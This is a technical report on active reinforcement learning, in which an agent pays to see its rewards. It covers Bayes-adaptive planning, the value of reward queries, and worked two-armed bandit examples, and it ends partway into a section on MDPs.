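# Bayes-adaptive planning for reinforcement learning with paid reward queries

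## What changes when an agent must pay to see its reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring high reward. Most methods assume that the agent sees the reward of every action it takes. In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees a reward only if it pays, so it must decide each time whether the information is worth the cost.

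*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) introduces the problem with a medical trial of two treatments. Giving either treatment costs little, but every extra patient adds £5,000 to the bill, because doctors must judge the result. After 200 trials, the difference in mean evaluation between the treatments is tiny, and the question is whether to continue. At £5,000 each, 200 evaluations cost £1 million, and at some point another one is no longer worth the money. The usual mathematical model of such a trial leaves out this cost, so the decision to continue experimenting depends only on the estimated difference between the treatments.

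### Where costly rewards come from

Designers of reinforcement learners often write the reward rule by hand before learning starts, which works for a board game. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that this may take too much work for driving in a busy city or holding a conversation, because people judge these activities by concepts such as safety and enjoyment, which an untrained agent does not understand. A person can instead judge the agent's actions as they occur. Only the actions the agent takes then need judging, but each judgement takes the person's time. In a January 2017 talk, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans presented active reinforcement learning as a way to reduce this work by having the agent select which of its actions the human labels.

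Expert time is expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to do this kind of work. At that rate, a fifteen-minute evaluation costs $100. Automated evaluation can be expensive too. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a software agent that needs an expensive end-to-end test to confirm its patch.

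In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described "semi-supervised" reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but its performance on all of them still counts. In the active version, the agent can request the rewards that would teach it most, and it should make few requests, although it is not charged for them. David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier then put an explicit price on each request. NeurIPS's *Poster Spotlight Talks 1* lists their paper in the programme of a 2016 workshop on interactive machine learning, and the paper appeared on arXiv in 2020. The name "active reinforcement learning" can mislead, because Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong had used it in 2008 for a different problem, finding which facts about an environment's dynamics matter most to the best policy.

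### States, actions and bandits

At each time step the agent is in a state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a numerical reward and a transition to the next state. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that gives the reward (or a probability distribution over rewards) for each state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not help predict what comes next.

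A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the total reward the agent collects. Chance affects both transitions and rewards, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many authors give later rewards less weight through a discount factor. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount can be left out when the length of the task is fixed and known, which makes the return a plain sum. Many tasks come in episodes. The agent runs from a starting state to an end, then starts again, keeping what it has learned. The horizon, T, is the number of rounds or episodes for which the agent will act. It matters here because an agent with a long future can use a piece of information many times.

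A bandit is an MDP with a single state, so the agent only has to choose which action to take in each round. The term comes from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe a gambler who faces a machine with several levers, or arms, and can learn how well each pays only by pulling it. In a Bernoulli bandit, arm k gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability θₖ and 0 otherwise. The medical trial fits this model, with the two treatments as arms and a recovery as a reward of 1. Thompson sampling itself was invented in 1933 for clinical trials.

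A gambler must choose between exploiting the arm that has paid best so far and exploring the others. In an ordinary bandit, exploring costs only what the gambler loses by pulling a worse arm, because observing the reward is free.

### Beliefs about an unknown reward

To decide whether information is worth buying, an agent needs a way to represent what it does not know. A Bayesian agent uses a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity. It starts with a prior distribution and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior when evidence arrives.

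A Beta prior makes the arithmetic easy for a Bernoulli arm. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Russo and colleagues explain that the agent adds one to α after a success and one to β after a failure, and the result is again a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

Suppose a doctor's belief about a new treatment's success rate starts at Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 1/2. The first patient recovers, so the belief becomes Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3. The second does not, and the belief becomes Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 1/2. Two more recoveries give Beta(4, 2) and a mean of 2/3 again. Another failure would lower the mean only to 4/7, about 0.57, whereas the earlier failure lowered it from 2/3 to 1/2, because one observation changes a belief less when the belief already contains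 more evidence. If the doctor treats a fifth patient and nobody evaluates the outcome, the belief stays at Beta(4, 2).

### The problem stated exactly

Schulze and Evans define an active reinforcement learning problem as a tuple (S, A, P, R, τ, c). The first four entries are those of an MDP, and τ is the time horizon. (In tasks with repeated episodes, τ is the length of one episode, and the number of episodes is a separate quantity.) The new entry, c, is the query cost, which is positive and in the same units as reward. The agent initially knows everything in the tuple except P and R.

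At step t the agent chooses an action aₜ together with a query flag iₜ, which is 0 or 1. The environment produces a reward rₜ and a next state in the usual way. If the flag is 1, the agent sees rₜ and pays c. If the flag is 0, it pays nothing and does not see the reward. Its return is

Return = Σₜ (rₜ − c · iₜ).

The sum includes every reward, whether or not the agent saw it. Similarly, a patient recovers or fails to recover even if no doctor evaluates the outcome. Suppose the rewards over four rounds are 1, 0, 1 and 1, each query has a cost of 0.5, and the agent queries only in the first two rounds. Its return is 3 − 1 = 2. The agent has seen only one success and one failure, so it can't know that the last two rounds went well and can only estimate its return. If unseen rewards did not count, an agent could avoid the consequences of a bad action by not querying its reward.

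In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward both adds to the agent's score and gives it evidence about what works. When the agent must pay to see rewards, they count toward its score whether or not it queries, so a query provides only the evidence. Querying therefore lowers the agent's net reward on that step by exactly c compared with taking the same action unqueried, and it can make up that loss only by improving later choices. Krueger and colleagues observe that in a bandit, the agent should try an arm it believes to be inferior only if it also queries the reward, since otherwise it gives up reward and learns nothing.

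The agent still sees the next state for free, so in an MDP it can learn where its actions lead without paying. Wang distinguishes active reinforcement learning from work where the agent pays to observe the state, and from "monitored" MDPs, where the agent sees rewards only through a monitor. Wang's own model also has a free but possibly biased proxy for the outcome. The setting in this report has no such proxy, so a step without a query gives the agent no evidence about reward.

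The problem resembles active learning, in which a program tries to learn an accurate predictor by choosing which data points a person should label. But the goal in active reinforcement learning is a high return, so the agent can leave large parts of the reward function unknown if knowing them would not change what it does.

### What the definition takes for granted

Krueger and colleagues state two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the agent can query only the action it is taking now, not a past or hypothetical one, and receives the answer immediately. The second is that the query cost is constant and known to the agent. Their definition also implicitly assumes that the answer is truthful, so the agent sees the reward it actually earned, which may be random but contains no evaluator error.

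None of these assumptions fits real evaluators well. Keeping a person on call to answer immediately is costly, and Krueger and colleagues suggest that a price that varies with the situation could reflect this. When the agent acts much faster than a human can respond, immediate answers are impossible. Even the medical trial fits imperfectly, since a treatment may take weeks to show its effect. An earlier framework, TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009), models delay and noise in a human teacher's responses, but the teacher usually judges an action's long-run value, not its reward.

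There is a better reason to limit questions to the current action. A human observer may notice features of the situation that the agent's state description omits, and can take them into account only when judging what is happening at that moment. If the description is complete, this reason no longer applies and it becomes reasonable to ask about other actions, as later work does.

### How the price shapes the problem

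Whether a query cost is high or low depends on how much reward is at stake. For example, in a two-armed Bernoulli bandit with uniform priors on both arms and a horizon of 40 rounds, an agent that never queries expects a reward of 1/2 per round, or 20 in total, whichever arms it pulls. The better arm has an expected success probability of 2/3, so even complete knowledge would add at most 1/6 to the expected reward per round. The first query can help only in later rounds, of which there are at most 39, so the information from all queries is worth at most 39/6, or 6.5.

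If one query costs more than 6.5, the agent should never query and should pick an arm based only on its prior. If a query costs 0.001, querying in every round costs 0.04 in total, so the agent can run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, always query, and lose almost nothing. If queries are free, the problem is an ordinary bandit.

At a cost of 0.5 per query, the figure Schulze and Evans use in their experiments, always asking would cost 20 and leave the agent with less than 7, far worse than never asking. A few well-placed queries might still be worthwhile, but an average of more than thirteen cannot be. If the horizon is shortened to 10 rounds, the ceiling on the value of information falls to 1.5, so the same cost allows at most three queries. The question in the medical trial likewise cannot be answered without knowing how many patients will receive the chosen treatment afterwards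 and what a recovery is worth in pounds.

In this middle range the agent has to choose its queries carefully, and looking one query ahead is not enough. Suppose each treatment in the trial went to 100 patients, and 61 recovered on the first and 60 on the second. With uniform priors, the posterior means are 62/102 and 61/102, or about 0.608 and 0.598. If the next patient on the first treatment fails to recover, its mean drops to 0.602, which is still higher. If the next patient on the second treatment recovers, its mean rises to 0.602, which is still lower. No single evaluation can change the doctors' choice, so a rule that considered only the next answer would give it no value and stop querying. But two failures in a row on the first treatment would lower its mean to 0.596 and reverse the order. Krueger and colleagues warn that greedy rules stop querying too early because one more data point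 seldom changes which arm looks best. To value a query properly, the agent has to consider whole sequences of possible answers and what it would do after each, which means planning over its own future beliefs.

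## How does a reward query become a move in a planning problem over beliefs?

An agent can plan over its own future beliefs if it treats its current belief as part of its state. Planning methods for MDPs need every transition probability and reward in advance, and a learning agent doesn't know some of them. But it knows its current belief, and Bayes' rule determines how each possible observation would change that belief. Including the belief in the state therefore makes the planning problem fully specified.

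### An unknown MDP becomes a known, larger one

In the ordinary case, the agent sees every reward for free. The environment has a state s, and the agent has a belief b, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. The pair (s, b) is called the belief state, or "hyperstate" in some papers.

When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to a new state s′. The agent doesn't know the true probability of that move, but it can average the probabilities across all the environments it considers possible, weighted by b. This average is the posterior predictive probability. The belief then changes from b to b′ by Bayes' rule, and the old belief and the observation fully determine the result. Murphy therefore writes the transition between belief states as the predictive probability of s′ times a term that equals 1 if b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule yields and 0 otherwise.

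Suppose a robot doesn't know how often a door opens when it pushes. It can represent its belief as a Beta distribution with two counts, say 3 for "open" and 1 for "shut", so it predicts that the door will open with probability 3/4. Pushing therefore leads to an open door and counts of (4, 1) with probability 3/4, and to a shut door and counts of (3, 2) with probability 1/4. The robot can calculate these probabilities without knowing the door's true probability of opening. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, generalizes this calculation by using one count for each possible next state, and notes that transitions between belief states still have the Markov property.

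In the resulting model, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, an action both earns reward and changes the agent's belief, so a policy that maximises expected return balances exploration against exploitation without a separate rule for exploring. But as van Hee (1978) remarks, the new problem has an essentially infinite state space even when the original has only a few states and actions, because every belief the agent might hold gives a different state.

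### From information patterns to hyperstates

In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), Bellman and Kalaba sorted decision problems into levels. At the lowest level, each decision has a fixed result. At the next, results depend on chance, and the decision maker knows the probabilities. Bellman and Kalaba focused on a level where the probabilities are fixed but unknown. They combined the physical state with an "information pattern", the decision maker's current distribution over what it does not know, and wrote a recurrence over both.

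A function that takes a whole probability distribution as its input is hard to compute with. Bellman and Kalaba avoided this difficulty in an example where a controller steers a quantity subject to random disturbances, each either 0 or 1. The controller doesn't know how often a 1 occurs, but given its prior, the only record of past disturbances it needs is the number of ones and the number of zeros. The information pattern therefore shrinks to two whole numbers. The doctor's Beta belief about a treatment can be reduced to two counts in the same way. Later that year, in *On adaptive control processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) applied the approach to control devices that learn from experience. They expected that digital computers would usually have to find the solutions numerically.

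*Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963), an MIT doctoral thesis, took the Bayesian approach to MDPs and allowed for uncertainty about rewards as well as transitions. *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (Martin, 1967) also began as an MIT thesis. Martin computed solutions by successive approximation, and van Hee reports that examples with only two states and two actions took a great deal of computing time. In 1970, Hinderer gave the first systematic proof that the original and enlarged problems are equivalent. Later authors take the name "Bayes-adaptive" from *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), which kept the full Bayesian model but used simulation and function approximation to look for good policies.

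Much of this literature assumes that the agent knows the reward function and is uncertain only about the transitions. When rewards cost money to observe, the agent's belief has to cover them too. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) gives the modern formulation, in which the agent has a prior over both transitions and rewards and plans with the mean reward under its belief.

### The query flag and the null reward

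Schulze and Evans add paid queries to this model with two changes. The first is to treat an action a and its query flag i as a single move, (a, 0) or (a, 1), so a bandit with K arms has 2K moves.

The second change is to what the agent observes. A move without a query produces no number, so Schulze and Evans have the agent receive a special symbol, the null reward ⊥, and specify that its belief does not update on this symbol. This follows from Bayes' rule because the agent sets the flag before the outcome occurs and, without a query, receives ⊥ with probability 1 under every possible reward function. Seeing ⊥ therefore leaves the relative probabilities of the reward functions unchanged. Missing data can be informative when the decision to record it depends on the outcome. For example, if doctors skipped the evaluation whenever a patient looked well, a blank in the records would be evidence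 of recovery.

Either move still shows the agent the next state:

| Move | The agent sees | Belief about rewards | Belief about transitions | Expected net reward now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, 0) | ⊥ and s′ | stays the same | updates on s′ | mean reward of a |
| (a, 1) | r and s′ | updates on r | updates on s′ | mean reward of a, minus c |

The table assumes that the agent's prior treats rewards and transitions as independent. If the agent instead believes, for example, that locked rooms tend to contain valuables, then finding a locked door also changes its belief about rewards without a query.

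Because the agent observes transitions without paying for a query, it can explore before it asks about rewards. Krueger and colleagues note that the best agent sometimes learns how the environment's state changes before it learns anything about rewards, so that it can direct its later queries better. For example, a robot might find out which rooms it can reach before paying anyone to judge what it does in them. In a bandit, there are no transitions to learn, so a pull without a query leaves the agent's belief unchanged and uses up a round.

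Unqueried rewards count towards the return, but the agent never sees them, so the planner adds up their expected values instead. Before each action, the expected reward given everything the agent has observed is the mean reward under its current belief. Because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, a policy that maximises the total of these means also maximises the expected total of the actual rewards.

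### The Bellman equation with query moves

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of the state that follows. For reward queries with a horizon of T rounds, it is

V_t(s, b) = max over (a, i) of [ r̄(s, a; b) − i·c + E V_{t+1}(s′, b′) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- V_t(s, b) is the highest expected return, net of query costs, that the agent can collect from round t to the end, starting in state s with belief b. After the last round nothing remains, so V_{T+1} = 0.
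- a, i and c are the action, the query flag and the query cost, as before.
- r̄(s, a; b) is the mean reward of action a in state s, averaged over the reward functions in the belief b.
- s′ and b′ are the next state and the next belief.
- E is the expected value over what the agent may observe, with probabilities that it computes from b.

The flag affects the equation in two places: it subtracts c, and it determines b′. Let θ stand for one possible environment, with its own reward and transition functions, and let b(θ) be the probability that the agent gives it. Then

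- for i = 0, b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(s′ | s, a, θ);
- for i = 1, b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(s′ | s, a, θ) · P(r | s, a, θ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The two updates differ only in the last factor, the probability of the observed reward r in environment θ. If the agent already knows the transitions, the factor for s′ is the same for every θ it considers possible, so b′ = b when i = 0.

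Krueger and colleagues specify that the agent decides whether to query after choosing its action but before seeing the next state, so the maximum over i is outside the expected value. An agent that could see the next state first would choose i separately for each s′, and could do at least as well.

In principle, the agent solves the equation backwards. In round T it takes the action with the highest mean reward and doesn't query, since no later round could use the answer. The values for round T then give those for round T − 1, and so on back to the start.

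### What a query is worth

Suppose the agent has settled on action a and is deciding only whether to query it. The mean reward r̄(s, a; b) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Write b_r for the belief after the answer r. When the agent knows the transitions, what remains is

net worth of the query = E V_{t+1}(s′, b_r) − E V_{t+1}(s′, b) − c.

If the agent is still learning the transitions, b in this formula stands for its belief after seeing s′, and b_r for that belief updated on the answer as well. The difference between the first two terms is the expected gain from the information. The agent should query action a, rather than take it unqueried, when this gain exceeds c. Krueger and colleagues state the same rule using the "expected value of sample information", a term from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 work on decision theory. Because V_{t+1} accounts for the best use of later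 queries, the gain includes the value of an answer that is useful only in combination with the next.

The agent must also choose between actions. In a bandit, suppose arm 1 has the highest mean reward under the current belief. To query arm 2, the agent must pull it and give up expected reward equal to the difference between the two means. Querying arm 2 is better than pulling arm 1 without a query only if the gain from the answer exceeds that difference plus the query cost c.

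In a small medical example, doctors have ten patients left to treat and are about to give the first a new treatment. Their belief about its cure rate is uniform, Beta(1, 1). They can pay to learn whether this patient recovers, but they can't do the same for later patients. They could also give the other nine an old treatment, which they know would cure four on average. If the first patient recovers, the new treatment's mean rises to 2/3 and the doctors expect it to cure six of the nine. If not, the mean falls to 1/3 and they expect it to cure three. The two results are equally likely, so without an evaluation the new treatment looks better, at 4.5 expected recoveries against 4. With an evaluation, the doctors continue the new treatment after a recovery (6) and switch to the old one after a failure (4), for an average of 5. The evaluation therefore adds half an expected recovery, and it is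 worth buying if it costs less than that.

Now suppose the old treatment cures only two of nine. The new treatment is better after either result, so the average with an evaluation is (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5, the same as without one. The doctors would learn just as much about the new treatment as before, but the gain is zero because they would choose it whatever the result.

### Why the gain is never negative

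The general proof has the same structure as the example. A plan here is a complete policy for the remaining rounds, including any further queries. For a fixed next state, the value of a belief is the highest expected return that a single plan can achieve over the environments in that belief. Without the answer, the agent must pick one plan for all the cases the answer would have distinguished. It can still follow that plan after seeing the answer, and its expected return is then the same, because the beliefs the answer might lead to average out to the current belief. Choosing the best plan for each answer can only match or raise that return.

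*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the best-known version of this proof, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Its central step is that a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums. The gain is zero when the same plan is best whatever the answer is. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another early version in a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

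Some rewards are not worth querying because learning them cannot change which plan is best. This is true of the reward for an unavoidable action, which every policy must take. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game, so its reward adds the same amount to the return of every plan. Querying such a reward can still be worthwhile if the prior links it to other rewards, because the answer might then inform a choice elsewhere.

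Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion of Good's result "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Looking must be free, it must not affect the events on which success depends, and the agent must update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. A patient who takes medicine more carefully because a doctor will check would break the second condition. The definition of active reinforcement learning satisfies the first two conditions, since it charges c separately and a query changes neither the reward nor the next state. Whether the last condition holds depends on the planner. An agent that will act at random after hearing the answer gains nothing from it, so the query has a net value of −c.

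The same reasoning rules out several popular shortcuts. Ma and Lee describe the "mean MDP", in which the agent averages over its belief and keeps that belief fixed while it plans. This can be a good approximation when rewards are free. With paid queries, the fixed belief means that b_r = b for every answer, so the planner computes a gain of zero and never queries. Schulze and Evans make a similar objection to Thompson sampling, which draws one environment from the belief and plans as if it were the true one. The agent therefore plans as if it already knew the rewards, and has no reason to pay for them.

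### Best by the agent's own prior

A policy that solves the Bellman equation is Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the highest expected return under the agent's prior. It may not be the best policy for the agent's actual environment. An agent that knew the true rewards would take the best actions and never query. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) notes that the Bayes-optimal policy's expected performance cannot exceed that of this fully informed policy. The two perform equally well if, for example, the prior puts all its weight on the truth.

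Some such standard is necessary because, as van Hee points out, no single policy is best in every possible environment, except in trivial cases. The prior provides one by assigning a weight to each environment. The main alternative is to judge a policy by its worst case. Krueger and colleagues cite worst-case results for bandits in terms of regret, which is the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm and never querying. Over n rounds, worst-case regret grows as n^(2/3) when rewards cost money and as n^(1/2) when they are free. But algorithms that aim at these growth rates ignore the size of c, which affects only the constant in front. That constant matters a great deal when deciding whether one more evaluation is worth £5,000, and the Bayesian formulation takes it into account.

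The disadvantage is that the answer depends on the prior, and paid rewards make a bad prior more dangerous. Suppose doctors have 1,000 patients to treat. They know that an old treatment cures 60%, and their belief about a new one is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.9. The new treatment really cures only 20%. Under this prior, perfect knowledge of the new treatment would gain them less than a millionth of a recovery, so at any realistic cost the Bayes-optimal policy is never to pay to see an outcome. They give everyone the new treatment and cure about 200 patients instead of about 600. If the outcomes were free to observe, the failures would typically bring the new treatment's mean below 0.6 after about 75 patients, and the doctors would switch.

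### The reward function as a hidden state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the full state of the environment. It receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes how to fit unknown parameters into this model by treating them as part of the state that the agent cannot observe. This approach began in control theory in the 1960s under the name "dual control".

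For paid reward queries with known transitions, the full state is the pair (s, θ), where θ is the true reward function. The agent sees s but not θ. After each move, it observes the next state and either the reward or ⊥. If the transitions are also unknown, they are part of the hidden state too. A standard POMDP can include rewards that count toward the return but that the agent doesn't see, because the agent updates its belief only on its observations, which need not include the reward.

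This problem differs from a typical POMDP in two ways. First, the hidden part of the state never changes, so an answer does not go out of date, whereas an agent tracking a moving target has to keep observing it. Second, the agent chooses whether to pay a fixed cost for each observation to include direct evidence about the reward function. Craig Boutilier had already used a POMDP in 2002 to plan questions about a person's preferences, but in active reinforcement learning each question is about an action the agent is taking at that moment, so the agent faces the action's consequences as well as the cost of the answer.

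## What does the best plan look like when the problem is small enough to solve exactly?

A bandit with two arms and one unknown quantity is small enough to solve by hand. The agent knows that the safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 every round. The risky arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 is either 0.8 (a good arm) or 0.2 (a bad arm), each equally likely at the start. A query costs 0.5.

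The agent's belief is a single number, b, the probability that the risky arm is good. The risky arm's mean reward is 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b), or 0.2 + 0.6b. At b = 0.5 this equals the safe arm's 0.5, so an agent that never queries expects 0.5 per round whichever arm it pulls.

### The first query

Only the risky arm is worth querying, and at b = 0.5 the agent loses no expected reward by pulling it. The pull succeeds with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a success raises b to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, which raises the arm's mean reward to 0.68. A failure lowers b to 0.2 and the mean to 0.32.

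After a success the agent stays with the risky arm and expects 0.68 per round. After a failure it switches to the safe arm and gets 0.5. The average is 0.59, which is 0.09 more per round than without the answer. The agent can use the answer in the remaining T − 1 rounds, so the first query has a net gain of

0.09(T − 1) − 0.5.

With six rounds this is −0.05, and with seven it is 0.04. The agent should therefore query from T = 7 onwards.

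At T = 20, the query cost cancels the first round's expected reward of 0.5, and the other 19 rounds add 0.59 each, for a total of 11.21. An agent that knew which kind of arm it faced would earn 0.8 per round from a good arm and 0.5 per round from the safe arm otherwise, for an average total of 13 over the 20 rounds.

| Rounds (T) | Never query | Query once, then choose | Bayes-optimal plan | Knows the arm |
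|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.90 |
| 7 | 3.50 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 4.55 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 11.21 | 11.21 | 13.00 |
| 30 | 15.00 | 17.11 | 17.17 | 19.50 |

At T = 20, knowing from the start whether the arm is good would be worth 3. The agent gains only 1.21 because it pays 0.5 for the query, gets the answer one round late, and sometimes gets a misleading answer, since a good arm fails one time in five.

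### When a second answer is worth paying for

Suppose the first query showed a success, so b = 0.8. If the agent queries again and sees another success, b rises to 16/17, about 0.94, and the risky arm is still the better choice. If it sees a failure, b falls back to 0.5, and the two arms are equally good. The agent has no reason to switch in either case, so a single further query gains nothing and costs 0.5.

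But a failure would return the agent to b = 0.5, where another query is valuable. Consider a plan that queries at b = 0.8, stops after a success, and queries once more after a failure. Let n be the number of rounds left, including the current one. The chance of a failure is 0.32, and the agent would then have n − 1 rounds left and could expect a net gain of 0.09(n − 2) − 0.5 from the extra query. The whole plan has a net gain of

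0.32 × [0.09(n − 2) − 0.5] − 0.5 = 0.0288(n − 2) − 0.66.

This is negative at n = 24 and just above zero at n = 25. With 25 or more rounds left, the agent should pay for an answer even though that answer alone cannot change its choice. A planner that valued only the next answer would stop at b = 0.8 no matter how many rounds remained.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) describes the same effect in other decisions with finitely many actions. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) finds that the value of repeating an experiment can follow an S-curve, with little gain from the first repetitions and more from later ones. An S-curve is almost guaranteed when each result is a success or a failure, and the tutorial compares relying on one such result to judging a baseball hitter after one turn at bat. It suggests choosing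 the number of repetitions that gives the highest average value per experiment.

An agent that can stop between queries does better than one that must commit to a fixed batch. If the agent at b = 0.8 had to commit to two queries, it would pay 1 instead of an average of 0.66, and the batch would be worthwhile only if at least 37 rounds remained.

After a first failure, when b = 0.2, a second query requires the agent to pull an arm with a mean of 0.32 instead of one with a mean of 0.5, so it loses 0.18 in expected reward on top of the query cost. Solving the Bellman equation backwards shows that the agent should query here only if 31 or more rounds are left. At T = 30, it therefore queries again after a success but not after a failure. The option to query again raises the value of the plan from 17.11 to 17.17.

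### The same arms under a different prior

Now suppose the agent starts at b = 0.2, with 20 rounds and the same two arms. Always pulling the safe arm earns 10. One success would only raise b to 0.5, so the agent would need two in a row to change its choice. The first query costs 0.68, including the lost reward. With probability 0.32, it brings the agent to b = 0.5 with 19 rounds left, where a further query has a net gain of 1.12. The expected gain is therefore 0.32 × 1.12, or about 0.36, which is less than 0.68, so the agent never queries. At this horizon, the Bayes-optimal agent queries in the first round only if its starting belief is between about 0.28 and 0.76.

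The two agents' expected returns over 20 rounds depend on what the risky arm is really like:

| Agent | Risky arm is good | Risky arm is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at b = 0.5 | 14.36 | 8.06 |
| Starts at b = 0.2 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Knows the arm | 16.00 | 10.00 |

If the arm is good, the agent that starts at 0.5 expects 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 from the first round. With probability 0.8, it then sees a success and earns 15.2 from the risky arm. Otherwise, it sees a failure and earns 9.5 from the safe arm. Its expected total is 14.36. If the arm is bad, the same plan does worse than never querying.

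Each plan is best on average under the prior used to compute it. If half of all risky arms are good, querying once earns 11.21 on average and never querying earns 10. If only a fifth are good, querying once earns 9.32. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, lists the optimality of the Bayesian design among the field's "myths" because other designs produce more successes for some true values of the arms.

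If the arm is good, an agent that starts with a belief of 0.2 keeps that belief until the last round and earns 6 less than an agent that knows the arm is good. The agent that starts at 0.5 can also get stuck. If a good arm fails on the one query, the agent plays safe for the remaining 19 rounds.

If rewards were free to observe, the agent that starts at 0.2 would try the risky arm. The first pull would lower its expected reward by only 0.18, and the chance of reaching b = 0.5 and learning more there would be worth at least 0.32 × 0.09 × 18, or about 0.52. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Bandits*, Clayton and Berry study the case with free observations, one known arm and one unknown arm. They show that pulling the unknown arm first is optimal whenever its mean is at least as high as the known arm's. When observing rewards costs money, equal means are not enough to make the agent investigate, as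 the example shows for horizons below seven.

A prior can stop an agent from learning even when observing rewards is free, but it has to be more extreme. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a prior over all computable environments. The paper constructs a "dogmatic prior", which gives high probability to an environment where any departure from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows that policy, it observes what it would observe if the threat were not real, so its belief in the threat never falls. It departs from the policy only if it expects very little reward from continuing. In the two-armed example, a belief of 0.2 is enough to stop the agent from learning without any threat, because the agent has to pay for the evidence that would correct it.

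In the example, the agent starts to query when the horizon reaches T = 31. Discounting can prevent this, because it limits how much the distant future counts. According to the 2019 survey, Rothschild (1974) and later authors proved that learning can remain incomplete in discounted bandits, even with unlimited rounds and free reward observations.

### Why a bandit agent queries first and then stops

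In every case above, the agent makes all its queries at the beginning. Krueger and colleagues explain why this holds for bandits in general. If the agent doesn't query in one round, it starts the next with the same belief and one fewer round in which to use an answer. A query can't have become more valuable, so one that wasn't worth its cost before still isn't.

In the example, the net gain from querying shrinks the longer the agent waits. At T = 20, querying in the first round has a net gain of 1.21. If the agent pulls the safe arm first and queries in round two, the net gain falls to 1.12, and each further round of delay lowers it by another 0.09.

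*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph et al., 2023) gives a shorter argument. If an agent decides whether to query using only what it has observed, and it doesn't query, its observations stay the same, so it never queries in later rounds either. This argument doesn't cover a Bayes-optimal agent, which also considers how much time remains, unless we add that an answer is less valuable when less time remains.

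Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove a stronger result. Any policy for a bandit with paid rewards, however it mixes queried and unqueried pulls, can be replaced by one that makes all its queries first, then repeats a single arm, and has no greater expected regret. The proof constructs the replacement as follows:

1. The new policy simulates the old one round by round. When the old policy would query an arm, the new policy really pulls and queries that arm, and feeds the answer into the simulation.
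2. When the old policy would pull an arm without a query, the new policy only writes down the arm's name and moves on to the next simulated round.
3. When the simulation reaches round T, the new policy picks one name at random from its list and pulls that arm for all the real rounds that remain.

The queries and their answers have the same probabilities as before. The unqueried pulls also have the same expected total reward, because the expected reward of a random name from the list is the average over the list. A Bayesian agent can do better than the random pick by choosing the arm with the highest mean under its final belief.

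The construction requires that the arms' reward distributions stay fixed, so that the agent can make a query earlier without changing what it is likely to see. It also requires that the agent learn nothing from an unqueried pull, so that the simulation can skip it. The argument still holds if the query cost differs between arms. But if a treatment's success rate drifted over the years, an agent that had stopped querying might have good reason to start again. The argument also fails if the situation varies between rounds, because the agent may meet a case that its earlier answers do not cover.

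### Which rewards matter in an MDP

The reward for an unavoidable action cannot affect which policy is best, and this is the extreme case of a more general rule. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s during an episode. The policy's expected return before query costs is the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, where r(s, a) is the mean reward. The difference between two policies is therefore

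Σ [d₁(s, a) − d₂(s, a)] · r(s, a).

An unavoidable action has the same d(s, a) under every policy, so its reward doesn't affect how policies compare. If policies take an action almost equally often, its reward has little effect on which policy is best.

Schulze and Evans built two small environments to illustrate this point. In both, the agent knows where each action leads but not what reward it gives, and only one state, the fork, has a choice between two actions.

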